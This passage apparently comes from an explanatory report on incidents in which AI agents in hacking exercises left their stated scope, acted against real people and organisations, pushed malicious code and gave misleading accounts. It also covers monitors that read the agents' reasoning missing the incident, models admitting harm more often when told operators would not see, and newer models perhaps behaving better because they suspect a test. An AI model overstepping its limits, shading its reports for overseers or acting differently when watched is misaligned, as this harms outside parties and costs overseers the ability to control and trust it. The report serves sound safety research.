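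Giving agents a way to stop may work better still, since these agents persisted partly because they had no working way to do so. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abort its task once and then seven more times later, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented it.

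### Whether the models knew better

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations for signs that it doubted its own claims. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into short English descriptions. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, but in 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. An internal representation of "real" also may not reflect the model's conclusion, since a network may represent a possibility that it rejects.

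Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. This suggests that some of the model's confidence depended on expecting operators to read its answers, but most private answers still denied any harm. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

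A sincere mistake in an agent's chain of thought can mislead a supervisor as thoroughly as a lie. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to the false conclusion that no real system was involved.

### Rates, safeguards and newer models

Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 21% of its runs in UK AISI's exercise, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 3% of its 35 runs. Neither figure is a base rate for agents in general, because all the runs used two hacking challenges and they weren't independent. UK AISI found that one agent had left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Some of the 19 actions were steps in a single plan.

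Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had neither internet access nor any reason to attack anyone. A rate of four in 481 million therefore means very little. A useful rate would be based only on runs in which an agent could have crossed a limit and stood to gain by it, and no investigator has that count for ordinary use.

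The incidents also happened without the usual safeguards. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it has released more widely, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary work because in hacking exercises the model is told to attack something, which most users never ask it to do.

Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic simulated these situations. In AISI's simulated scope test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 was also the most likely to act against outsiders or leave its test environment in Anthropic's tests, one of which was inspired by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. In a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by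 leaving the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. In September, Anthropic offered some evidence for the training explanation by showing that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

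Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued the attack in the replays of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model suspected that they were testing its conduct.
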